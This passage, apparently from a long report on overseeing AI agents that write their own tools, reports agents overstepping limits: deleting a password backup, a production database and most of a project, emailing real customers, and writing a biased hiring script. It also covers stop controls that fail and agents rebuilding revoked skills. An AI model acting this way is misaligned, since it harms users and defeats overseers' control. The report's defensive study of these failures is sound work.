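| Containment while running | Enforce limits on files, network and output | Sandboxes in Codex and Cursor |
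| Log of every change | Show when the script changed and why | OpenClaw's history of learned skills, in part |
| Release gate | Require approval before use in sensitive areas | Optional review in Hermes and OpenClaw, without special rules for such areas |
| Rules for shared skills | Settle who owns a published copy and how to take it down | Public catalogues, which have removed malicious skills after reports |

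Li wrote the list mainly with malicious skills and public catalogues in mind, so the monitor for descriptions and the rules for sharing matter little for a skill that never leaves one developer's computer.

The missing manifest matters much more. The `allowed-tools` field only adds permissions, while an operator needs a complete list of permissions for each skill, with everything else blocked. Without that list, a sandbox can't automatically limit deploy-staging to the one server it needs and block all servers for a skill that needs none. The operator has to set the same limits for all skills or write each skill's limits by hand.

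No product in the table has all eight. Li similarly finds plenty of research on attacks and partial defences but few systems that protect a skill from creation to retirement. An operator can combine several products, but they don't share their findings. For example, if a scanner notes that a script deletes files, the approval classifier won't receive that warning when the script runs a month later.

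### When the permitted action is the wrong one

An agent can do harm without exceeding its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, was a backup of passwords and keys. Four agents got this request (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands), and three of them deleted the backup. A tidying tool has to be able to delete files in the folder, so an ordinary limit on access wouldn't have prevented this. Staging would have prevented it if the user had noticed `.env.old` among the other names in the list of deleted files.

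The smallest sufficient access can also be hard to identify. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones had more than one smallest set of permissions, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. An operator of deploy-staging could face a similar choice between a key that can delete files in one folder and a key that can write to several folders but never delete. Neither key is simply narrower than the other. The paper sensibly recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

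Models don't yet choose permissions well, though they can learn. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent decides which tools and files each of its helpers may use. With the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the precision of file permissions was only 35.4%, because the model gave helpers access they didn't need. The researchers then trained it on examples built from skills, whose written instructions indicate which files and tools each step requires. Precision rose to 59.5%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 45.0% to 56.6%, so tighter permissions didn't make the agent less useful. The result suggests that a clear SKILL.md can help set a tool's limits, as long as the steps in it are right.

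Limits also need upkeep, because they tend to widen. Wang and colleagues found some form of boundary on agents' access in 16 of 21 systems. Each click on "always allow" expands that access, and no system had a principled way to narrow it again. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development work.

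Tight limits give users a reason to remove them. In one report that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers judge a limit by how often it blocks legitimate work and how much trouble it causes users, as well as by the attacks it stops.

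Temporary access would reduce the need for such all-or-nothing choices. The script uses the deploy key for perhaps a minute of a two-hour session, but a fixed sandbox leaves the key available the whole time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a monitor that opens access for one step and closes it afterwards. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds that an agent that has changed itself shouldn't automatically keep its old permissions, and that a fixed ceiling should limit its permissions however well it has performed. For deploy-staging, this could mean that any edit to the script suspends its access to the key until somebody confirms it, and that the script never gets a key to the public website, no matter how many times it has deployed successfully.

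Limiting a tool's access won't catch every fault. For example, a script meant to anonymize patient records might leave in ages and postal codes while only reading one file and writing another, as it should be allowed to do. The best chance to catch the fault is just before someone sends the result to the research group, and only if the approval request shows a few rows of the file instead of its name.

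## Can a tool be withdrawn once the agent has used it?

An operator can usually use one command to stop an agent from loading a saved tool again. It is much harder to stop work that has already begun, find every copy of the tool and repair what it did. OpenClaw and Hermes both keep earlier versions of the skills their agents write, so an operator can often undo a bad edit if somebody notices it in time.

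### Four meanings of revocation

An operator who claims to have revoked deploy-staging could mean any of four things:

1. Stopping new loads. The skill is gone from the agent's catalogue, so the next task starts without it.
2. Stopping running work. Sessions that have already loaded the skill no longer follow it, and deployments they have queued don't go ahead.
3. Removing copies. No other folder, computer or skill still contains the procedure.
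4. Reversing effects. Somebody has restored the deleted files and repaired whatever else the tool did.

Archiving or deleting a skill only stops agents from loading it in the future. Running sessions, existing copies and the effects of past use each need separate work, and some effects are permanent, such as an email the tool has already sent.

### Undo in OpenClaw

OpenClaw copies the whole skill into a history folder before every change, including archiving and restoring, and keeps the newest ten copies of each skill. A separate list records the author, time and a short reason for each change, and holds the latest 500 changes per agent.

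OpenClaw's Undo button reverses all the changes from one background review. It restores each skill to its earlier copy and archives any skill the review created. A user can also restore a single skill to any saved version, or write "undo" in the conversation to have the agent reverse the changes. OpenClaw saves the current copy first, so the user can also reverse a mistaken undo.

An edit to a skill may not take effect until the agent's next turn. The current turn keeps the list of skills it started with, although an agent that reads the skill file again during the turn may get the new text. A worker that received its own copy uses that copy until the turn ends. The delay hardly matters for a short reply, but an agent on a long job could follow the old instructions for hours.

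### Deleting and archiving in Hermes

In Hermes, the agent can delete a skill outright, and a user can archive one, which moves its folder out of the catalogue. A background process, the curator, also archives skills that nobody uses. These are the current defaults in Nous Research's *Curator* and OpenClaw's documentation:

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| History | Newest 10 copies of each skill | Every change, until the log exceeds 5 MB |
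| What one undo restores | A whole skill, or everything one review changed | The files that one change touched |
| Unused skills | Archived after 30 days | Marked stale after 14 days, archived after 30 |
| Check for unused skills | At most once a day | Every 7 days, after 2 idle hours |
| Automatic merging | On, during background reviews | Off in the curator |

(One passage in the Hermes manual still gives 30 and 90 days for stale and archived skills, but the configuration it prints has 14 and 30.)

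The curator never deletes a skill by itself. If an operator turns merging on, Hermes saves a snapshot of the whole library before each weekly merging run and keeps two snapshots, so the third run removes the first snapshot. The log of single changes goes back further, and a skill that the agent deleted can be restored from it. The log may be incomplete, because Hermes makes a change even if it can't write the log entry.

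The curator manages only skills that the background review created, unless the user hands over others. It would ignore deploy-staging, because the agent saved that skill during a job. In the manual's sample report, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone. Users can pin a skill to protect it from deletion, but the agent can still edit a pinned skill.

### A faulty skill after two weeks

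Suppose OpenClaw's agent saves a skill called deploy-staging on a Monday. The next day, after three deployments, the developer says that the pages on the staging site look empty. In its second edit to the skill, the agent adds a step that loads the latest customer data onto the staging server. Every later deployment makes the staging site send a reminder email to real customers.

Over two weeks the agent edits the deploy-staging skill 12 times and uses it for 30 deployments. A background review then adds the skill's steps to a broader skill named release-site and archives deploy-staging. That afternoon a customer writes to ask why they received 27 reminders.

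Each edit saved the copy before it, and the merge saved one more, which makes 13 copies. OpenClaw has kept ten:

| Version | Contents | Still there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The skill as the agent first saved it | No |
| 1 | After the first edit, the last good version | No |
| 2 | After the second edit, with the faulty step | No |
| 3 to 12 | Later edits, all with the faulty step | Yes |

The tenth edit after a copy is saved removes that copy, so the twelfth edit removed the last good version. If the fourth edit or a later one had introduced the fault, a good copy would still exist.

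Undoing the changes can make things worse. Restoring deploy-staging without naming a version brings back version 12, which has the faulty step. Undoing the merge removes the step from release-site, but it also puts deploy-staging back in the catalogue with the step intact. The operator's best choice is to leave deploy-staging archived and delete the step from release-site by hand, which is easy because the fault is one extra line. If the second edit had removed a warning, the operator would have to remember what the warning said.

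In Hermes, the log would probably still hold the good version, since a skill this small takes up little space. But rolling back the second edit restores the file as it was before that edit, so any later improvements to the file are lost too. An operator who wants to remove one edit and keep the rest needs ordinary version control, such as Git, for the skills folder.

After fixing the skill, the operator has to find out what it did:

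| Question | Where to look | Does OpenClaw keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| When did the step appear, and why? | List of changes | Yes, with a short reason |
| What were the exact instructions each day? | Saved versions | Only the last ten |
| Where did the steps go in the merge? | Archive entry | Yes, it names release-site |
| Which sessions used the skill? | Log of each use | The skill list has only a count and the last date |
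| What did each deployment do? | Server and email logs | No, these are outside OpenClaw |

The 500-entry limit is no problem here, because the agent would have to make about 36 changes a day to fill the list in two weeks. There is no record of which session used which version, but the operator can work this out by comparing the times in the server log with those in the list of changes, or by searching old conversations.

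Two proposals would make it simple to look up which skills a run used. *SkillsVote*, a system for managing skill libraries by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), records which skills each run received and afterwards works out which shaped the result. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) would keep a skill fixed for a whole session and log every attempted change, with hashes from before and after and the operator's decision, so that each deployment belongs to one identifiable version. Merges need especially good records because, as Li points out, a bad structural change can break many later uses.

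The operator can delete the customer data from the staging server, but nobody can recall the emails.

### Work that is already under way

Cancelling an agent's task may not stop a deployment that the agent has already started. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that their stop, cancel and timeout controls did less than their names imply.

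Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the usual signs of a successful stop can mislead. In the staging example, the developer might cancel the task, see the program exit, and revoke the key it started with. But if the agent has already sent the job to a build service with its own login to the server, that service can still deploy the site ten minutes later.

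Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that would catch this:

1. The system ends the original permission, so that no one can issue new permissions based on it.
2. Every service that can still act, such as the build service, starts refusing work that depends on the ended permission.
3. The system accounts for jobs in transit. Two services can each report an empty queue while a job is on its way from one to the other.
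4. The system confirms the stop only with complete evidence. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

Work may continue if another valid permission also covers it, but the system has to explicitly switch the work to that permission. This avoids shutting down a colleague's deployments along with the faulty one. In a small set of tests without real services, the late action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that ended the permission without making the services refuse the action. It failed in the runs that ended the permission and also made the services refuse.

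Few operators have anything this thorough. The rest can still list the services that act on the agent's behalf, such as build queues and scheduled jobs, and check each one after a cancellation.

According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, removing a skill from the shared library doesn't remove it from sessions that have already selected a version. The operator has to detach it from each of those sessions. Even then, an agent that has read the instructions may still have them in its conversation, so starting a new session is safer.

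### Copies and dependencies

An agent can also rebuild a deleted skill from what is left in old conversations, memory, archives and similar places. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 88 cases designed to contain usable remains. Without a defence, the skill was recovered in all 88. With the paper's defence, which cleans up the remains and watches for attempts to put the skill back into use, it was recovered in 10. Because of how the cases were designed, these results don't measure how often recovery happens in ordinary work, but they do show that a skill's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that the procedure is gone.

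Deleting a skill in Nous Research's Hermes can bring back an old copy. If two folders contain a skill with the same name, Hermes uses the one in the folder with priority and hides the other. Deleting the developer's deploy-staging could expose an older deploy-staging in the team folder, and the next deployment would use that one. An operator should search every skill folder for the name before treating the skill as gone.

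Removing a skill can also remove a safeguard. The first step of deploy-staging is to run the tests and stop if any fail. Without the skill, the agent improvises the next deployment with no instruction to run them. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a skill for streaming from a living-room camera, which requires the consent of everyone affected. If a developer tests only requests where everyone has consented, deleting that rule doesn't change the results. Hermes bundles, which load several skills together, add another risk. If one skill is missing, Hermes loads the rest and leaves the agent a note, so the agent could continue a release without the backup skill. It is usually better to replace a faulty skill with a corrected one than to remove it without a replacement.

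### Withdrawals from a marketplace

The documented withdrawals mostly involve malicious skills on ClawHub. In February 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. That month, ClawHub removed a skill that posed as ClawHub's command-line tool, one day after the security company Snyk discovered it. But Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant named clawdhub1 was still available and had almost 100 installations. Unit 42, the security team of Palo Alto Networks, later found five more malicious skills, and OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts behind them, according to TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

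ClawHub's moderators can also withdraw a single version. Their instructions, which appear in Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, describe a command that permanently removes that version and, if a safe version exists, makes it the latest.

These measures protect people who haven't installed the skill yet. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users not to install a skill that moderators have hidden, quarantined or revoked. OpenClaw checks community skills when a user installs or updates them, but its documentation describes no automatic removal from computers that already have a copy, so the user has to uninstall it. Users can run a command to check an installed skill against ClawHub's stored verdict, and OpenClaw promises public notice when malicious content reaches users through a failure of the platform. These steps help only users who run the check or see the notice.

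Updates can also fail to replace a bad copy. In Hermes, the background review may improve a skill that came from a marketplace. Hermes then treats the skill as locally edited and skips it during updates, to protect the user's changes. If the original author fixes a dangerous fault, users whose agents have edited the skill don't get the fix unless they force the update.

None of these cases involves a skill that an agent wrote for itself. Such a skill has no publisher or moderator to discover a problem, so the operator has to do both jobs. But a skill that has never left one agent's folder is much easier to track down than one with a hundred unknown users.

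### Keys and passwords

The faulty step in deploy-staging needed a password for the customer database. Archiving the skill doesn't change that password, so the agent can still use it in another script, and so can anyone who copied it. This is easy to overlook in Hermes, which can store a skill's keys in a settings file outside the skill's folder. The operator has to cancel the password or key at the service that issued it. This is much less disruptive if each skill has its own key, because cancelling a shared one also breaks every other tool that depends on it.

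Temporary permissions reduce the need to remember to withdraw access. In controlled tests, *Lingering Authority* compared a monitor that withdrew each permission after the step it was granted for with one that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. The agent later tried to reuse old permissions ten times under each monitor. The first monitor blocked all ten attempts, and the second allowed them all.

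Keys that an agent passes on to other agents are harder to cancel. In some systems, an agent can give another agent a more limited version of its key without contacting the service that issued the key, so the service may not know which agents have one. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls the revocation of keys passed from agent to agent "largely unsolved".

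### Can undo replace approval?

OpenClaw now relies on undo by default, and there is a good case for it. After a few runs, a user can judge a skill by what it did, without having to imagine what could go wrong, as they would when approving it in advance. Approval also isn't reliable, since a reviewer could easily have accepted "load the latest customer data" as a helpful step. Every operator needs a way to withdraw tools, even one who reviews them all first.

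Undo works well when the fault is visible and the damage is easy to repair. If a skill puts the morning's emails in the wrong order, the user notices the same day, undoes the change and loses nothing important. Undo works badly when the fault is hidden, like the ages and postal codes left in patient records. It also can't help when the skill never changed. Every saved version of deploy.sh, for example, would delete the colleague's uploaded test files.

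The damage depends largely on how long it takes somebody to notice. At about two deployments a day, a developer who checked the second edit that afternoon would have limited the faulty deployments to one or two. There were 27 because nobody acted until there was a complaint.

The default notices are too weak for a system that depends on people noticing changes. OpenClaw shows them only in its browser app. Hermes writes a report after each curator run and keeps its log of changes, but somebody has to open them. In OpenClaw, an operator can improve on this with a plugin that uses the `skill_changed` hook to react to every change to a learned skill. The plugin could send the new lines to whoever is responsible for the server, for example through Slack.

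An operator can use both approval and undo. In OpenClaw's `propose` mode, applying a draft also saves the previous version, so a reviewer who misses a fault can still restore that version. I would use both for deploy-staging.

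## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it has no general measure of how well people must do it and no specific rule for tools that an agent writes after its approval. Such a tool can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of the whole system, but the threshold is still unclear. Singapore's guidance on agents isn't binding, but it goes further on approval fatigue and recommends checking whether human oversight still works.

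### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, a closed list in eight areas that include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that deploys an ordinary website.

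The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that uses a recruitment agent today therefore has about a year to prepare.

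Systems already in service before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools could lose this exemption. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

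### What Articles 12, 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator that buys an agent is normally the deployer, and one that builds an agent for its own use is both.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

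- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar

The provider has to make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

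Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use could present a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months.

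Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make automatic logging possible. The logs have to help identify risks and situations that may lead to a substantial modification, so a provider whose agent writes its own tools has good reason to log each new one. If the agent edits a script every day, a short version history, such as the ten copies of each skill that OpenClaw keeps, won't cover the six months for which logs must be kept.

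None of the three articles requires a person to approve each change to a system.

### A recruitment agent writes a scoring script

Suppose a retailer buys an agent that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops. The provider has completed a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. The agent's original formula counts relevant skills and years of experience. Six months later, the HR department complains that new staff leave too soon, and the agent writes itself a new script:

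```
def score(person):
    return (2 * person["matching_skills"]
            + person["years_in_shops"]
            - 3 * person["years_out_of_work"])
```

Two applicants each have eight matching skills and six years of experience. One has worked without a break and gets 22 points. The other spent two years at home with a child and gets 16. If the agent shortlists only applicants with at least 18 points, no recruiter will see the second application. The script runs without errors, but it puts people who took time off for childcare or illness at a disadvantage.

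The agent was high-risk before it wrote the script and remains so afterward. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts scoring and ranking as evaluation even when a person makes the final decision, provided the score appreciably influences it. Adding human review therefore doesn't by itself exempt a company from the rules. One of the draft's examples is software that rates applicants' backgrounds as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews each case, but the rating heavily influences who gets through, so the software is high-risk. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026), written by lawyers, also warns that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption".

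Splitting an agent into smaller parts doesn't make it exempt. A script that only converts CVs to a common file format may be exempt as preparatory work. But if the agent converts, scores and shortlists applications as linked steps towards hiring, the Commission would judge those steps as one system.

### Is the script a substantial modification?

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either alter the purpose for which the system was assessed or affect its compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

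Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company continues to use the system (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider needn't repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses several changes to a retailer's recruitment software. Together with the definition, its analysis suggests these answers for the agent:

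| What the new script changes | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It uses the same formula but runs faster | No, compliance and purpose stay the same |
| It adjusts the weights within limits that the provider planned and documented | Probably not |
| It adds an unplanned penalty for career gaps | Probably, if it noticeably affects accuracy or bias |
| It scores applicants for every job at the company, not only shop jobs | Unclear |
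| It also scores current staff for promotion | Very likely, because the purpose changes |

The main uncertainty about the penalty is how much it has to change the results. The retailer could measure its effect by running the old and new formulas on last year's applications. If the old one shortlisted 40% of women and 42% of men, and the new one shortlisted 28% and 41%, it would be hard to argue that the change was routine. If the figures moved by half a percentage point, the provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree. The length of the script doesn't settle the question, because CERRE's examples include a change of scoring weights that involves no new code.

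CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria for what counts as a substantial modification and lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on software in medical devices already provides. It also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. These checks would matter if the agent had introduced the penalty in six half-point steps that each looked minor. But CERRE warns that they would add to companies' work.

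### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation aren't substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that replaces its own scoring script arguably fits that description, although the lawmakers may have been thinking mainly of models that adjust themselves to new data.

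A provider can't describe a script that doesn't exist yet, but it can specify what any future script may do. For the retailer's agent, the documentation might set these limits:

1. The script may use only matching skills and years of experience.
2. Neither weight may move more than 20% from its original value.
3. The agent must run the old and new scripts on the same 500 test applications, and no group's shortlisting rate may fall by more than two percentage points.
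4. If a script fails any of these checks, the old one stays in use.

The penalty for career gaps would not satisfy the first limit. A sentence such as "the agent may improve its scoring" would protect the provider much less because it doesn't specify any particular change or limit the effects.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and that this choice affects who has to reassess the system later. Even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But if a new script stays within them, the agent could start using it without a new assessment, and Article 43 doesn't require a person to read it first.

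### Who is responsible for the script?

Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. If the HR department told the agent to penalise career gaps, the retailer presumably made the change. If the agent added the penalty without being told to, using a feature that the original provider sold, the retailer could argue that the original provider is responsible.

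An approval step could weaken the retailer's argument, because a recorded click would show that the retailer accepted the change. The Act doesn't directly address modifications that the system itself makes, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The question is even harder with a general office assistant. Suppose an HR employee gives the assistant 200 CVs, and it writes the same script. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk also becomes its provider, and Data Protection Report gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. But CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to an agent that moves into a high-risk task without anyone deciding to use it for that.

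Under the draft guidelines, an assistant would count as high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising shows people using the assistant to choose staff. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules.

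The retailer must assign people to oversee the agent and its script from day to day, whoever the provider is. They don't all have to be programmers, and a recruiter may be the best person to recognise that a penalty for career gaps is unfair. But the recruiter sees only the shortlist, so they need a plain-language explanation of the new formula. Someone who can read the code should check that the explanation is accurate. The Act doesn't explicitly require this division of work, but it is hard to see how the retailer's overseers could interpret the scores correctly without it.

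### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. The framework isn't limited to high-risk uses, so it is relevant to deploy-staging as well as to recruitment.

The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. It notes that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", so it recommends that organisations require approval at important points, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. For the recruitment agent, a sensible point would be just before it first uses a new formula on real applicants.

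IMDA also considers automation bias a growing problem as agents become more capable. It recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and the May 2026 version of its guidance added monitoring of how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

IMDA recommends setting limits during planning, such as which tools and outside systems an agent may use. These limits wouldn't stop the new scoring script, which needs only the access the agent already has. The May version also recommends change management, so that small changes don't have outsized effects. That could catch the script if the retailer treats scripts written by the agent as changes to the system.

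In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before agents that write their own tools became common. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and that they be able to switch off a system whose behaviour doesn't fit its intended use. These recommendations apply to agents too, but leave each organisation to decide which new tools need approval.

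### Would a nominal approval be enough?

Suppose the retailer's agent sends a recruiter the message "The agent wants to update its scoring script. Approve?" and the recruiter always agrees within four seconds.

The message probably fails Article 14 if it is the main safeguard, because it doesn't help the recruiter understand the change or interpret the new scores. The provider could fix this by adding the code, a plain explanation, a comparison of shortlists and a stop button. The provider might then meet its duty even if the recruiter kept clicking after four seconds, since Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do.

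The retailer has its own duty under Article 26, which it would clearly fail to meet if the recruiter had no training or wasn't allowed to refuse. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that assume an organisational chart proves oversight.

The case is harder when a trained engineer has the authority to refuse scripts but approves them just as quickly. The retailer could say that it assigned the right person. A regulator could reply that an engineer with 60 scripts to check each day lacks the "necessary support", or that the retailer isn't properly monitoring the system. The regulator's reading seems better to me, because training and authority don't help much when the engineer has no time to look at the scripts. No court can have tested this reading yet, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

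*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines a related weakness, the Act's uneven division of responsibility for automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable people to be aware of the bias, but the people who rely too much on the output usually work for the deployer.

The retailer would also fail to meet IMDA's recommendations unless it audited the approvals. An audit should quickly raise doubts about a reviewer who spends four seconds on each review and never refuses. Under NIST's framework, the retailer would have to assess the approval process as well as document it, but it could choose its own test.

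None of these texts sets a general standard for how many faults an overseer should catch. The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This safeguard sets a minimum number of reviewers but no standard for how well they review.

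IMDA's two indicators come closer to measuring careful review, but they can also mislead. A recruiter who waits a minute before every decision and refuses every tenth script at random would look careful on both. The retailer would learn more by checking which scripts the recruiter refused.

### Should the law set measurable duties?

The Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and power grid controls, so a single minimum review time would be too long for some and too short for others. CERRE also warns that rigid criteria could soon be out of date, and that companies may stop improving their systems if too many updates need a new assessment. For example, removing the penalty for career gaps also changes the scoring formula, and the retailer shouldn't have to wait months to do it. Companies that supported CERRE's work would benefit from lighter rules, but the warning is still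 a good reason not to treat every new script as a substantial modification.

Reviewers could also easily meet a fixed numerical requirement without reviewing anything. If the law required 30 seconds per approval, they could open the request and look at something else for 30 seconds.

Vague duties make it hard for companies to know whether they comply and for regulators to prove violations. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* criticises the Act for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. The experiment with Anthropic's testers supports this concern, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were free to refuse them.

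Technical standards could make the duties more specific without a change in the law. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards for high-risk systems were originally due in April 2025, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but following a national guide doesn't give companies the same presumption of compliance.

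A standard could require deployers to measure their oversight without setting the same pass mark for everyone. For example, the retailer might plant 20 faulty scripts, known as canaries, in the approval queue over a year and record how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected only three, the retailer would have to improve the review or stop the agent from changing its own scoring.
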